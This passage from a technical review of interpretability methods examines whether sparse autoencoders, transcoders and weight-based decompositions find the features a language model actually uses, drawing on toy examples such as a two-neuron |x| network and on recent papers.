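These conditions are demanding, because real activations include parts that no sparse code explains exactly, and many combinations of features never occur in text. Under a second theorem with weaker conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones if its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee covers an atom only if it is common compared with all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary combined. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows like the square root of the dictionary's size,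 which gives about 360 for 131,072 features, ignoring constants. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. In tests on two text embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't optimize for sparsity, the overlap was at most 15%.

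The theory also predicts that when a broad feature splits into narrower ones, as the base64 feature did, the broad feature will return once the dictionary is large enough. A feature for words beginning with "a" followed this pattern, but its initial decline disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more active features. A feature may therefore split because the limit on active features is too tight, even though the network's representations haven't changed.

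This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the most frequently active features tended to appear in every SAE and the rarest in only one. Larger dictionaries contain more rare features, so they should overlap less with each other.

The second theorem applies to any sufficiently accurate sparse dictionary, whatever algorithm learned it. The worry about strong extractors can therefore be tested by training K-SVD and an SAE on the same activations and comparing their dictionaries. If the theory is right, the two should share their most common directions. An SAE's simple encoder can detect these, so K-SVD's strength would be a concern only for directions the SAE didn't also learn.

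But a unique dictionary wouldn't necessarily be the one the network uses, because the theory requires only that the features it calls accessible be recoverable. The embedding models are also a poor test of access, because the vectors studied are the models' final output. The results are evidence that these vectors have a stable sparse description, but they don't show whether a language model's layers process their inputs in the same terms.

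### Features keep changing after the scores settle

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations. Reconstruction was already close to its final level at 5 million. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations matched those learned from 500 million, rising to 29% at 50 million. The highest match we could expect may be well below 100%, because two SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds may share less than half of their features.

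Two extractors can therefore have nearly equal reconstruction scores and almost entirely different features. So DB-KSVD's flat reconstruction curves don't show that its dictionary had settled, and its SAEBench scores don't show that it found the same features as an SAE.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data come to agree as both amounts grow. The proof assumes that training approaches the best possible loss and that every dictionary achieving this loss contains the same features. The results with different seeds cast doubt on both assumptions, so more data alone may not be enough to make SAEs agree.

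### The assumptions in the objective

Better optimisation also can't correct a loss that favours the wrong dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues point out that an ordinary SAE's loss treats each activation separately. An image model produces one activation for each small patch of the image, and shuffling the patches wouldn't change the loss. Minimising this loss amounts to assuming that each patch's features are independent of its neighbours'. But in real images, an object such as a tree or a ceiling covers many neighbouring patches. Ordinary SAEs often split such an object, using one feature for part of it and different features for the rest.

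Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into two parts. The loss encourages one part to agree with neighbouring patches and leaves the other to capture local details such as edges. On artificial images it recovered the known concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 settings, although the image generator was based on the same two-part model. On DINOv2 its features matched whole objects and regions better, but its reconstructions lost some fine detail.

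A Spatial-SAE's encoder uses information from neighbouring patches. A single neuron that receives only one patch's activation doesn't have this information, but a later attention layer could supply it. Limiting an extractor to one activation at a time would therefore be stricter than the network's own limits, and could exclude features that the network computes by combining several positions.

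## Structure in the activations that the network never reads

Most extractors, even those with good algorithms and objectives, learn from activations alone. In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this is a basic limitation. They claimed that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation tends to find features of the activations instead of features of the network.

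Features of the activations describe how the activations vary, for example by giving the shortest description of them in bits. Features of the network are the ones that make its computation simplest to describe. One could look for these by drawing a diagram with a node for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature helps to compute another, then choosing the features that give the fewest arrows. The two sets of features need not match. A feature of the activations that is not also a feature of the network may be a statistical artefact that no later computation uses.

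### Four ways to find the wrong features

A simple example is a network that receives two numbers, x and y. In the data, every pair (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the network never learned this and treats the numbers as unrelated. Its activations still lie on a curve because they are functions of the input, so an extractor may identify this curve as an important feature. Real text contains far more regularities than a finite network can learn to use, and many of them also appear in the activations. Fully describing the activations could therefore be harder than fully describing the network.

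In the second example, the network does use the curve, but divides it up differently than an SAE does. Suppose the curve runs through ten dimensions, and the SAE covers it with 500 features, each active on one short stretch. The network covers it with 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and very closely along a few stretches that matter for the task. Most of the 500 features will match none of the 100 directions, and only the later layers show which stretches matter. GPT-2 small has something like this curve. SAEs trained on the input to its first layer find a set of features that together encode a token's position in the text.

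The third example involves objects that are red or blue, and square or circular. The network stores colour and shape in separate directions, and its later layers read them independently. Two dictionaries of four features can describe these activations. One contains red, blue, square and circle, and needs two active features for each object. The other contains red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, and needs only one. A method that favours sparse codes will learn the second dictionary, whose features combine colour and shape, and a stronger sparsity penalty only favours it more.

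The last example is about by-products of a computation. ReLU neurons can't compute x² exactly, but a weighted sum of ten of them can approximate it with straight segments. The next layer reads only that sum, which is one direction in the ten-dimensional space of the neurons' activations. The other nine dimensions contain by-products of the approximation. An extractor will probably report several directions in this space, none of them the one for x².

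This would be easy to spot if the layer did nothing else. But suppose a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions in superposition, each using ten neurons. Each neuron then contributes to 20 functions on average, and the by-products of different functions overlap. Many by-products would still look meaningful to someone reading the texts that activate them, because each is active mostly on inputs related to one function.

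### Two neurons that compute |x|

A smaller version of the last example can be worked out completely. Two neurons receive a number x and compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The next layer adds their outputs, which gives |x|, the size of x without its sign. An SAE trained on the two outputs finds one feature for positive numbers and one for negative numbers:

| x | Activation | "Positive" feature | "Negative" feature | Value the next layer reads |
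|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The SAE's two features reconstruct every activation exactly, with one active feature at a time and a total strength of 3 when x is 3. The next layer reads the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1. A dictionary containing only that direction would reconstruct (3, 0) as (1.5, 1.5) at best, losing half of the squared length. Adding directions for the difference between the neurons would make the reconstruction exact again, but would require two active features with a total strength of about 4.2. Neither alternative has a lower training loss than the positive and negative features at any value of the sparsity penalty λ.

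But the next layer's value doesn't depend on whether x was positive. An explanation such as "this layer detects positive numbers" would predict the feature's activity perfectly and misdescribe what the network does with it. A simple removal test would still count the positive feature as used, because removing it when x is 3 changes the next layer's value from 3 to 0. Moving the 3 from the positive feature to the negative one changes nothing, which shows that the network uses the features' combined strength but not the distinction between them.

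A weak encoder does not protect against this mistake. Each of the two features is one of the network's own neurons, so no encoder could be simpler. A later neuron could recover the sign by subtracting one output from the other, but none does. Bricken and colleagues' worry about strong extractors is therefore separate from this worry about activations, and solving one may not help with the other.

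Suppose we change one weight in the example so that the next layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. The next layer now receives x itself, so the sign matters. The two neurons' activations are the same in both networks, so any extractor that learns from them alone must give the same features for both. Better optimisation or more data can't fix this, because the activations don't contain the information that distinguishes the networks.

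### Objections and replies

Several readers objected that the examples don't prove that the approach fails, and the Apollo researchers agreed. The examples show that an extractor can report artefacts, but not how many of a real SAE's features are artefacts. Artefacts may well be rarer in a language model than in these small cases, because many regularities in text help to predict it and training doesn't favour writing features the network can't read. An extractor can't find the right features for every possible set of later weights, but it might do well on those that training tends to produce.

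Others replied that people can repair wrongly divided features afterwards by looking at the later layers. If red squares and red circles are the only red objects, adding up the effects of those two features gives the effect of red. The |x| example can be repaired in the same way, since the next layer gives both features the same weight. The researchers answered, as in the argument about raw neurons above, that this step is the whole task. The repair is also much harder when a layer computes thousands of functions at once than when it has two neurons.

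A third objection was that an extractor might detect from the activations alone that colour and shape vary separately. The researchers accepted that SAEs sometimes learn separate features. If k features from each of two groups are active at once, there are k² active pairs but only 2k active separate features. With three from each group, there are nine pairs but six separate features, so a well-tuned SAE should learn the separate ones.

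This count assumes that a composed feature is active whenever both of its parts are, which a sparse code doesn't require. If red, blue, square and circle are all present at equal strength, their sum equals "red square" plus "blue circle", so the code can use two composed features instead of four separate ones. Variation in strength is a better reason to expect separate features. If an object is strongly red but only roughly square, its activation isn't a multiple of the "red square" direction. The theory of atomic features relies on the same kind of variation.

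But even when the separate features give the sparser code, the network may not use them. A later layer might instead have a neuron that responds only to red squares, because that makes the next step easier to compute. The network may also use separate features when a combined feature would give the sparser code.

Finally, weights can't be interpreted on their own either. If we know that a network separates A from B but not what A and B are, we can conclude little about whether it is safe, and finding out what they are requires looking at data. This is a good reason to keep studying activations, though not in isolation. The researchers wanted to combine activations with information from later layers or from the weights, as transcoders and parameter decomposition do, but doubted that any published method could handle all four examples.

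### Untrained networks

If an extractor's results mostly reflect the data, it should do almost as well on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained Top-k SAEs, with 32 active features, on five versions of each model:

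- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model)
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

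They calculated explanation scores for 100 random features from each SAE. Their method was much like that of O'Neill and colleagues, except that the language model judged whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised versions were also closer to each other on measures of reconstruction accuracy than either was to the control.

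The gap was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that explanation scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Loss recovered can't be used for comparison here, because a random network predicts text badly whether or not one replaces its activations.

A random network still passes information along, which helps explain these results. If an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any weight matrix gives another sparse sum with the same strengths and new directions. So if the token embeddings have sparse structure, a random layer can preserve it. Heap and colleagues also found that random layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs, even when the inputs are plain noise. They didn't determine which effect matters more in a transformer.

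The features themselves were different in the randomised models, where each typically responded to a single token, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". The written explanations could make these features sound more sophisticated. One feature deep in a fully randomised model activated most strongly on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation described nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

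Heap and colleagues measured this difference by using entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers compute more abstract features. In randomised models, the average was lower and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

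The paper's first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The title was later revised to identify the metrics as the problem, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. Their explanation scores also seem insensitive to reconstruction quality. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only four active features and twice as many features as dimensions reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar explanation scores.

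A harder test can separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing transformers by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained models. In text, a feature that only records which token was present looks meaningful, because many words stand for a concept by themselves. But a feature for forks in chess, where one piece attacks two others at once, requires some computation because no single move represents a fork.

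A score that an untrained network also reaches is therefore no evidence of learned computation, but a particular feature may still be used. A trained network, like a random one, may have a "papers" feature because the input contained the word, and later layers may still use it to predict what comes next. An effect on the output doesn't show that the network learned to use a feature, because changing almost any direction in a random network's activations also changes its output. Comparison with an untrained network can identify uninformative scores, but it can't show which individual features the trained network uses.

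### Random dictionaries

Another test keeps the trained network and randomises the extractor. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first used artificial data to show that good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE has found the true features. They made 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with 20 active on average, and trained four types of SAE. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of activations, found only three features. The fourth type, an ordinary Top-k SAE, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but Top-k found 43% of the features and the others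 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

A wrong dictionary can reconstruct well because the SAE chooses which directions to use for each activation. Twenty directions fixed in advance would capture only about 20% of the variance in 100 dimensions, but choosing a good 20 out of 3,200 for each activation captures far more. The test was hard because, by the formula for typical sparse codes given earlier, even a solver with the true dictionary would need about 200 dimensions to recover the codes exactly. But the Top-k SAE's success shows that the directions could be learned in the easier setting.

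Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, training could change each direction, but it had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

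| Version | Variance explained | Concept accuracy, one feature | Concept accuracy, five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Concept accuracy is SAEBench's sparse probing measure, on which guessing would score 0.5. The editing score comes from tests such as replacing some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

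Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their restricted versions match fully trained SAEs, but no single version does so on every measure. Their main comparison uses the random decoder for concept accuracy and the near-random decoder for editing. They report significance tests for three model layers, with three training runs for each SAE. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-feature concept accuracy, and 20 of 30 for editing. On the two other layers, every version had an editing score close to 0.5, so the editing test could hardly have separated good dictionaries from bad ones there.

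The near-random decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with another direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the decoder can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, but their calculation rules out only close matches. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with a direction at right angles to the start, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and concept accuracy to 0.64.

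The random encoder is the most relevant to accessibility. Each of its units is a neuron with random weights and a tuned threshold, so a single neuron in the network could compute any of its features. A rule that admits every feature a neuron could compute would therefore admit all 73,728, although nothing suggests that Gemma uses any of them. Most weren't easy to interpret, but about 30% had explanations that were right on more than 70% of test examples, where guessing would be right on half. The average for fully trained BatchTopK SAEs was 90%, and for the near-random decoder it was 88%.

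Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs. They recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new extractor and checking how far it beats them on each measure. A large gap would show that learning the directions, or the patterns of activity, improved the score on that measure. It wouldn't show that the network uses the features, because an extractor could also produce the gap by fitting regularities in the data.

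### Correcting for the number of features

With tens of thousands of features, some will appear related to almost any concept by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. A feature counts as real only if it is more strongly related to the outcome than its copy is.

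Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled by people as positive or negative. He took an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-70M and kept the 512 features with the highest average activation on these sentences. He then trained a classifier to predict the label from these features and their knockoffs together. Each feature's score was the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

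If a feature adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a target of 10% false discoveries, the method finds the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

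The threshold came out at 0.158, and 129 features reached it. By this rule, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. A feature for baseball should fail this test even if the network relies on it whenever a text mentions baseball. A feature can also fail because another feature carries the same information. He describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, but the method uses negative scores because chance produces them. The method also generates knockoffs as if feature strengths followed a bell curve, whereas SAE feature strengths are mostly zero and never negative, so the guarantee is only approximate here.

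Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the label doesn't establish causal importance. The test compares features with people's judgements of the text, so a feature can pass without affecting anything the network does. Using the network's own output as the outcome would come closer to testing whether the network uses a feature, but it still wouldn't catch every artefact. In the |x| network, the positive and negative features both help to predict the output, so both should pass, although the network doesn't use the difference between them.

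### Changing the training text

A network's weights don't change with the texts used to study it, so if an extractor finds different features when trained on different texts, the texts must have influenced the result. The Apollo researchers reported that SAE features depend heavily on the training dataset. In the tests of the theory of atomic features, SAEs trained on different collections of text also found features that overlapped only partly.

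Some of this difference is harmless. An SAE that never sees Arabic can't find a feature for Arabic script, even if the network has one and uses it constantly. A missing feature may therefore only reflect the extractor's data. The difference is more worrying when both collections contain the same concepts in different combinations. If every square in the extractor's training data is red and every circle is blue, no extractor can separate colour from shape from the activations alone. The network may have learned the distinction from other examples, in which case it would treat a blue square correctly.

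SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds also differ in the features they learn, so low overlap between datasets might have little to do with the datasets. Isolating the effect of the text would require training several SAEs on each dataset and checking whether SAEs trained on different datasets share fewer features than SAEs trained on the same one. Even a feature that appears with every dataset and seed could be a regularity common to all the texts. The sign of x, for example, would reappear in any dataset that contained both positive and negative numbers.

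## Extraction methods that take the network's computation into account

If two networks can have the same activations but use them differently, an extractor needs more information than the activations contain. Some methods get this information from the network's output, some from the change a single layer makes to its input, and some from the weights.

### Training on the output

Dan Braun, Jordan Taylor and colleagues kept the SAE but changed what it has to get right. Their end-to-end SAE, from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), puts its reconstruction in place of the activation, runs the rest of the network, and compares the new next-token probabilities p̂ with the original ones p. Training minimises

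D(p, p̂) + φ‖f(x)‖₁

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The loss has no term for the activation itself, so the SAE can leave out anything that doesn't affect the output.

This is enough to get the |x| network right, where the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons. The table compares three candidate features when x is 3 and the activation is (3, 0).

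| Candidate feature | Direction | Strength | Effect on the sum per unit of strength | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive number | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of the neurons | (1, 1)/√2 | 2.12 | 1.41 | 3 |
| Difference between the neurons | (1, −1)/√2 | 2.12 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE doesn't learn the sum as a feature because the sum reconstructs the activation badly. End-to-end training doesn't penalise that error, since the next layer gets 3 either way. It favours the sum, which needs less strength than the positive-number feature and also works for negative numbers.

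On GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs needed less than half as many active features per token as ordinary SAEs to preserve the same amount of the network's performance. They also needed fewer features in total, and their features were no less interpretable.

But a reconstruction could produce the right output probabilities while putting the later layers into states they never normally reach. Braun and colleagues saw signs of this, so they also trained a version that penalises errors in the later layers' activations. This version preserved performance about as well and kept those activations much closer to their original values.

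Neither version solves the problem of combined features. A "red square" feature preserves the output just as well as separate features for red and square, so the sparsity penalty still favours the combination.

### Weighting features by their gradients

Another approach takes less compute. It uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a feature's strength changed slightly. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), Jeffrey Olmo and colleagues introduced the gradient SAE, a Top-k SAE that takes these gradients into account when selecting which k features to keep. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions preserved the network's performance better than an ordinary Top-k SAE's, and its features worked better for steering the network.

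Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use gradients after training instead. They start with a Matryoshka SAE, a set of nested dictionaries in which the smallest must reconstruct the activation on its own. They score each feature in the smallest dictionary by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the next-token loss along its direction, and take a high percentile of this score over many tokens. Then they keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze those features' encoder weights, reset everything else, and train again.

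After seven rounds on the middle of Gemma-2-2B, 197 of the dictionary's about 65,000 features had survived both of the last two selections. SAEs trained around these features did better on several SAEBench measures. The features' survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because each round started with the previous round's encoder weights.

In the |x| example, the last column of the table is the strength multiplied by the gradient. The difference between the neurons scores zero, so a gradient method would correctly discard it. But the positive-number feature and the sum both score 3, so the score gives no reason to prefer the sum, which is the feature the next layer reads. Martin-Linares and Ling also still train on reconstruction, which favours the positive-number feature. Their score can only choose among features already learned through reconstruction.

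The gradient of the next-token loss is also close to zero when the network gives the correct token a probability near 1. A feature can therefore score low on the tokens the network predicts most easily, even if the network relies on it for those predictions. Taking a high percentile of the scores over many tokens helps, as long as the network gives the correct token a lower probability on some of them.

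### Transcoders

Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda took a different route in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it reads the input to an MLP layer and tries to predict the layer's output. Its loss is

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

where T(x) is the transcoder's prediction and f(x) is its code. Each feature now describes a step of computation: its encoder weights show what it detects, and its decoder direction shows what it adds to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

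Transcoders also make it easier to trace a computation through several layers. If feature i in one layer has strength f_i(x) and decoder direction d_i, and feature j in a later layer has encoder weights e_j, then the direct contribution of i to j is about

f_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

The first factor depends on the input, but the second is the same for every input. With an SAE on each side of an MLP layer, the connection between two features passes through all the layer's neurons and varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues used the two-factor form to study how GPT-2 small completes a phrase such as "from 1737 to 17" with a later year.

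Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose compared the two designs in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) and found that transcoder features had significantly better explanation scores. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output alongside the sparse features. This reduced the prediction error without making the features harder to interpret.

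A transcoder trained on the |x| computation, from x to the sum, learns one feature for positive numbers and one for negative. But both features have the same decoder direction, since each adds to the same output. The transcoder therefore shows that the layer discards the sign, which an SAE on the two neurons can't.

### Structure that passes through a layer

A transcoder only needs to predict one layer's output, and later layers may leave much of that output unused. The transcoder has to reproduce the unused structure too.

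Suppose a layer rotates a two-dimensional input by 90 degrees, and every input lies along one of the three arrows A, B and C, which are 120 degrees apart. The network processes two coordinates and has not learned that there are three kinds of input. A transcoder can still learn three features, each of which detects one arrow and outputs the rotated version. These features predict the layer's output perfectly with only one active at a time. Describing the rotation by its two coordinates usually takes two active features, so the sparsity penalty favours the three arrow features.

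A skip transcoder avoids this mistake because its linear map can do the whole rotation, leaving nothing for the sparse features to compute. But if the layer also applies a ReLU after rotating, the linear map can't reproduce the whole layer, and the three kinds of input may reappear as features.

Lucy Farnik, Tim Lawson and colleagues tried to make the computation itself sparse in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They train two SAEs together, one on a layer's input and one on its output. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives whose entry J_ij says how much output feature i changes when input feature j changes slightly. With k features active on each side, at most k² entries can be nonzero, and the loss includes the penalty

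(λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

in addition to the two reconstruction errors. A low penalty means that each output feature depends on only a few input features.

Farnik and colleagues found that the penalty made the Jacobian much sparser while only slightly worsening reconstruction. They could also make the Jacobian sparser for trained language models than for the same models with random weights, a distinction that most explanation scores make less well. This suggests that the penalty detects something the network learned in training.

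The penalty doesn't solve the rotation problem, though. If both SAEs learn the three arrows, each input arrow affects only its rotated version, so the Jacobian is as sparse as it can be. The penalty favors simple connections between features on the two sides of a layer, which include those produced by structure that passes straight through.

### The right output from the wrong computation

Even if every feature in a layer's output matters, a transcoder may compute that output differently from the layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this a failure of mechanistic faithfulness and demonstrates it on a small example. An explanation that gets the mechanism wrong may work on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones, where people would most want to rely on it.

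In the example, a layer replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. It handles every number separately, using the same two neurons as the |x| network. Each number in the training data is usually zero and otherwise falls between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right features, two for each number.

Olah then makes one input appear repeatedly in the training data:

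p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The correct features need three active entries for this input, one for each 1. A transcoder can save two of them by adding a feature that recognises p as a whole. For example, the feature

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

has the value 1 on p and is off on most other inputs. If its decoder writes that value into the first three outputs, it produces (1, 1, 1) alone. The transcoders did learn a feature of this kind when p made up only 5% of the data. They also adjusted the ordinary features for the first three numbers so that these stayed off on p.

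The result is correct on p, but the explanation is wrong. If we change the first input from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, while the feature above gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The feature makes the second and third outputs depend on the first input, which they don't in the real layer. Someone who read the transcoder's features would conclude that the layer had memorised p, when only the transcoder had.

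The false feature appears when the transcoder's training data contains repetition and the sparsity penalty rewards handling the repeated input with fewer features. Olah found that the product of these two factors predicts when memorisation appears. Ordinary text contains plenty of repetition, such as licences and famous quotations. But a language model may itself memorise a famous quotation, and then a feature for it would be correct. The transcoder's prediction error can't be used to distinguish a correct feature from a false one.

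### Matching derivatives

The layer and the false feature do differ in their Jacobians. For the first three numbers at p, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The Jacobian of the feature above has a one in all nine places. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's:

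‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Here it is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would cost too much, but one can multiply both by a random vector and compare the results, which gives the same answer on average. (Farnik and colleagues' penalty has a different purpose. It makes a Jacobian sparse without requiring it to match anything.)

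The penalty removed the memorised feature in the toy example, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly inaccurate. It should also help with the rotation. When only one feature is active, the transcoder's Jacobian can describe a response in only one direction, whereas a rotation responds to changes in two directions. Comparing derivatives in effect tests the transcoder on inputs near the real ones, including some that never appear in the data.

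A transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but still contribute to the Jacobian. Matching the network's Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable if the network has superposition. If the network spreads a feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains one strong response for the active feature and nine weak ones that are by-products of sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched all ten responses would also reproduce this interference. Olah describes the study as very preliminary, and it didn't include a test on a language model.

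### Transcoders that compensate for one another

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLP layers of a small language model (67 million parameters) with transcoders trained to preserve the model's output. They trained some transcoders on the original model's activations and others on activations that included the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers, then tested each set on both kinds of activations. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose from its original 2.71.

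| Transcoders trained on | Increase in the training condition | Increase in the other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | As little as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | As little as 0.32 | About 1.6 to 2.2 |

A transcoder that had learned what its layer does would work on both kinds of activations. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the second set of transcoders had learned to correct errors made by earlier transcoders, which no layer of the original model does. Poor performance on unfamiliar activations doesn't prove that the mechanism is different, because an approximation can be faithful where it was trained and inaccurate elsewhere. But it does show that training on the output encourages transcoders to work together in ways unrelated to the original layers.

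Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust. Replacing a single layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. The two remedies are therefore somewhat in tension. Training on the output removes structure that no later layer uses, but it also leaves the extractor freer to compute that output differently from the network.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in the network's computation, because a feature in one layer can write directly to every later layer. Suppose that in the real network, feature 1 activates feature 2, which activates feature 3. A cross-layer transcoder can let feature 1 activate both of the others directly. The predictions may be the same, but the explanation omits feature 2's effect on feature 3.

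### Splitting the weights

SAEs and transcoders are new networks that imitate parts of the old one. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into parts. In its basic form it has three requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Only a few of them are needed to produce the network's output on any one input.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The first requirement links the parts to the network, and the second is analogous to sparse coding. Without the third, the entire network could count as a single part.

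Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They use gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output on each input, keep only the parts that contribute most, and train the parts so that the reduced network still gives the right answer. They keep each part simple by penalizing the rank of its matrices. (A rank-one matrix reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output.) On toy networks with known correct decompositions, the method recovered individual features from superposition, separated computations that shared neurons, and identified mechanisms spread over several layers.

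The method was resource-intensive because each part was as large as the network. For a model with 28 million weights, 10,000 parts would contain 280 billion numbers. Gradients can also give inaccurate estimates of the effect of removing a part completely.

Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one parts:

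W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Part c reads the direction v_c from the activation and writes the direction u_c. A matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one part of it takes only 3,840 numbers to specify.

A separate helper network looks at the activations and gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. Training then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

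where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 may be on, off, or anywhere in between. The loss penalises both changes in the output and high importance values, so the helper network learns to mark a part as important only when the output depends on it.

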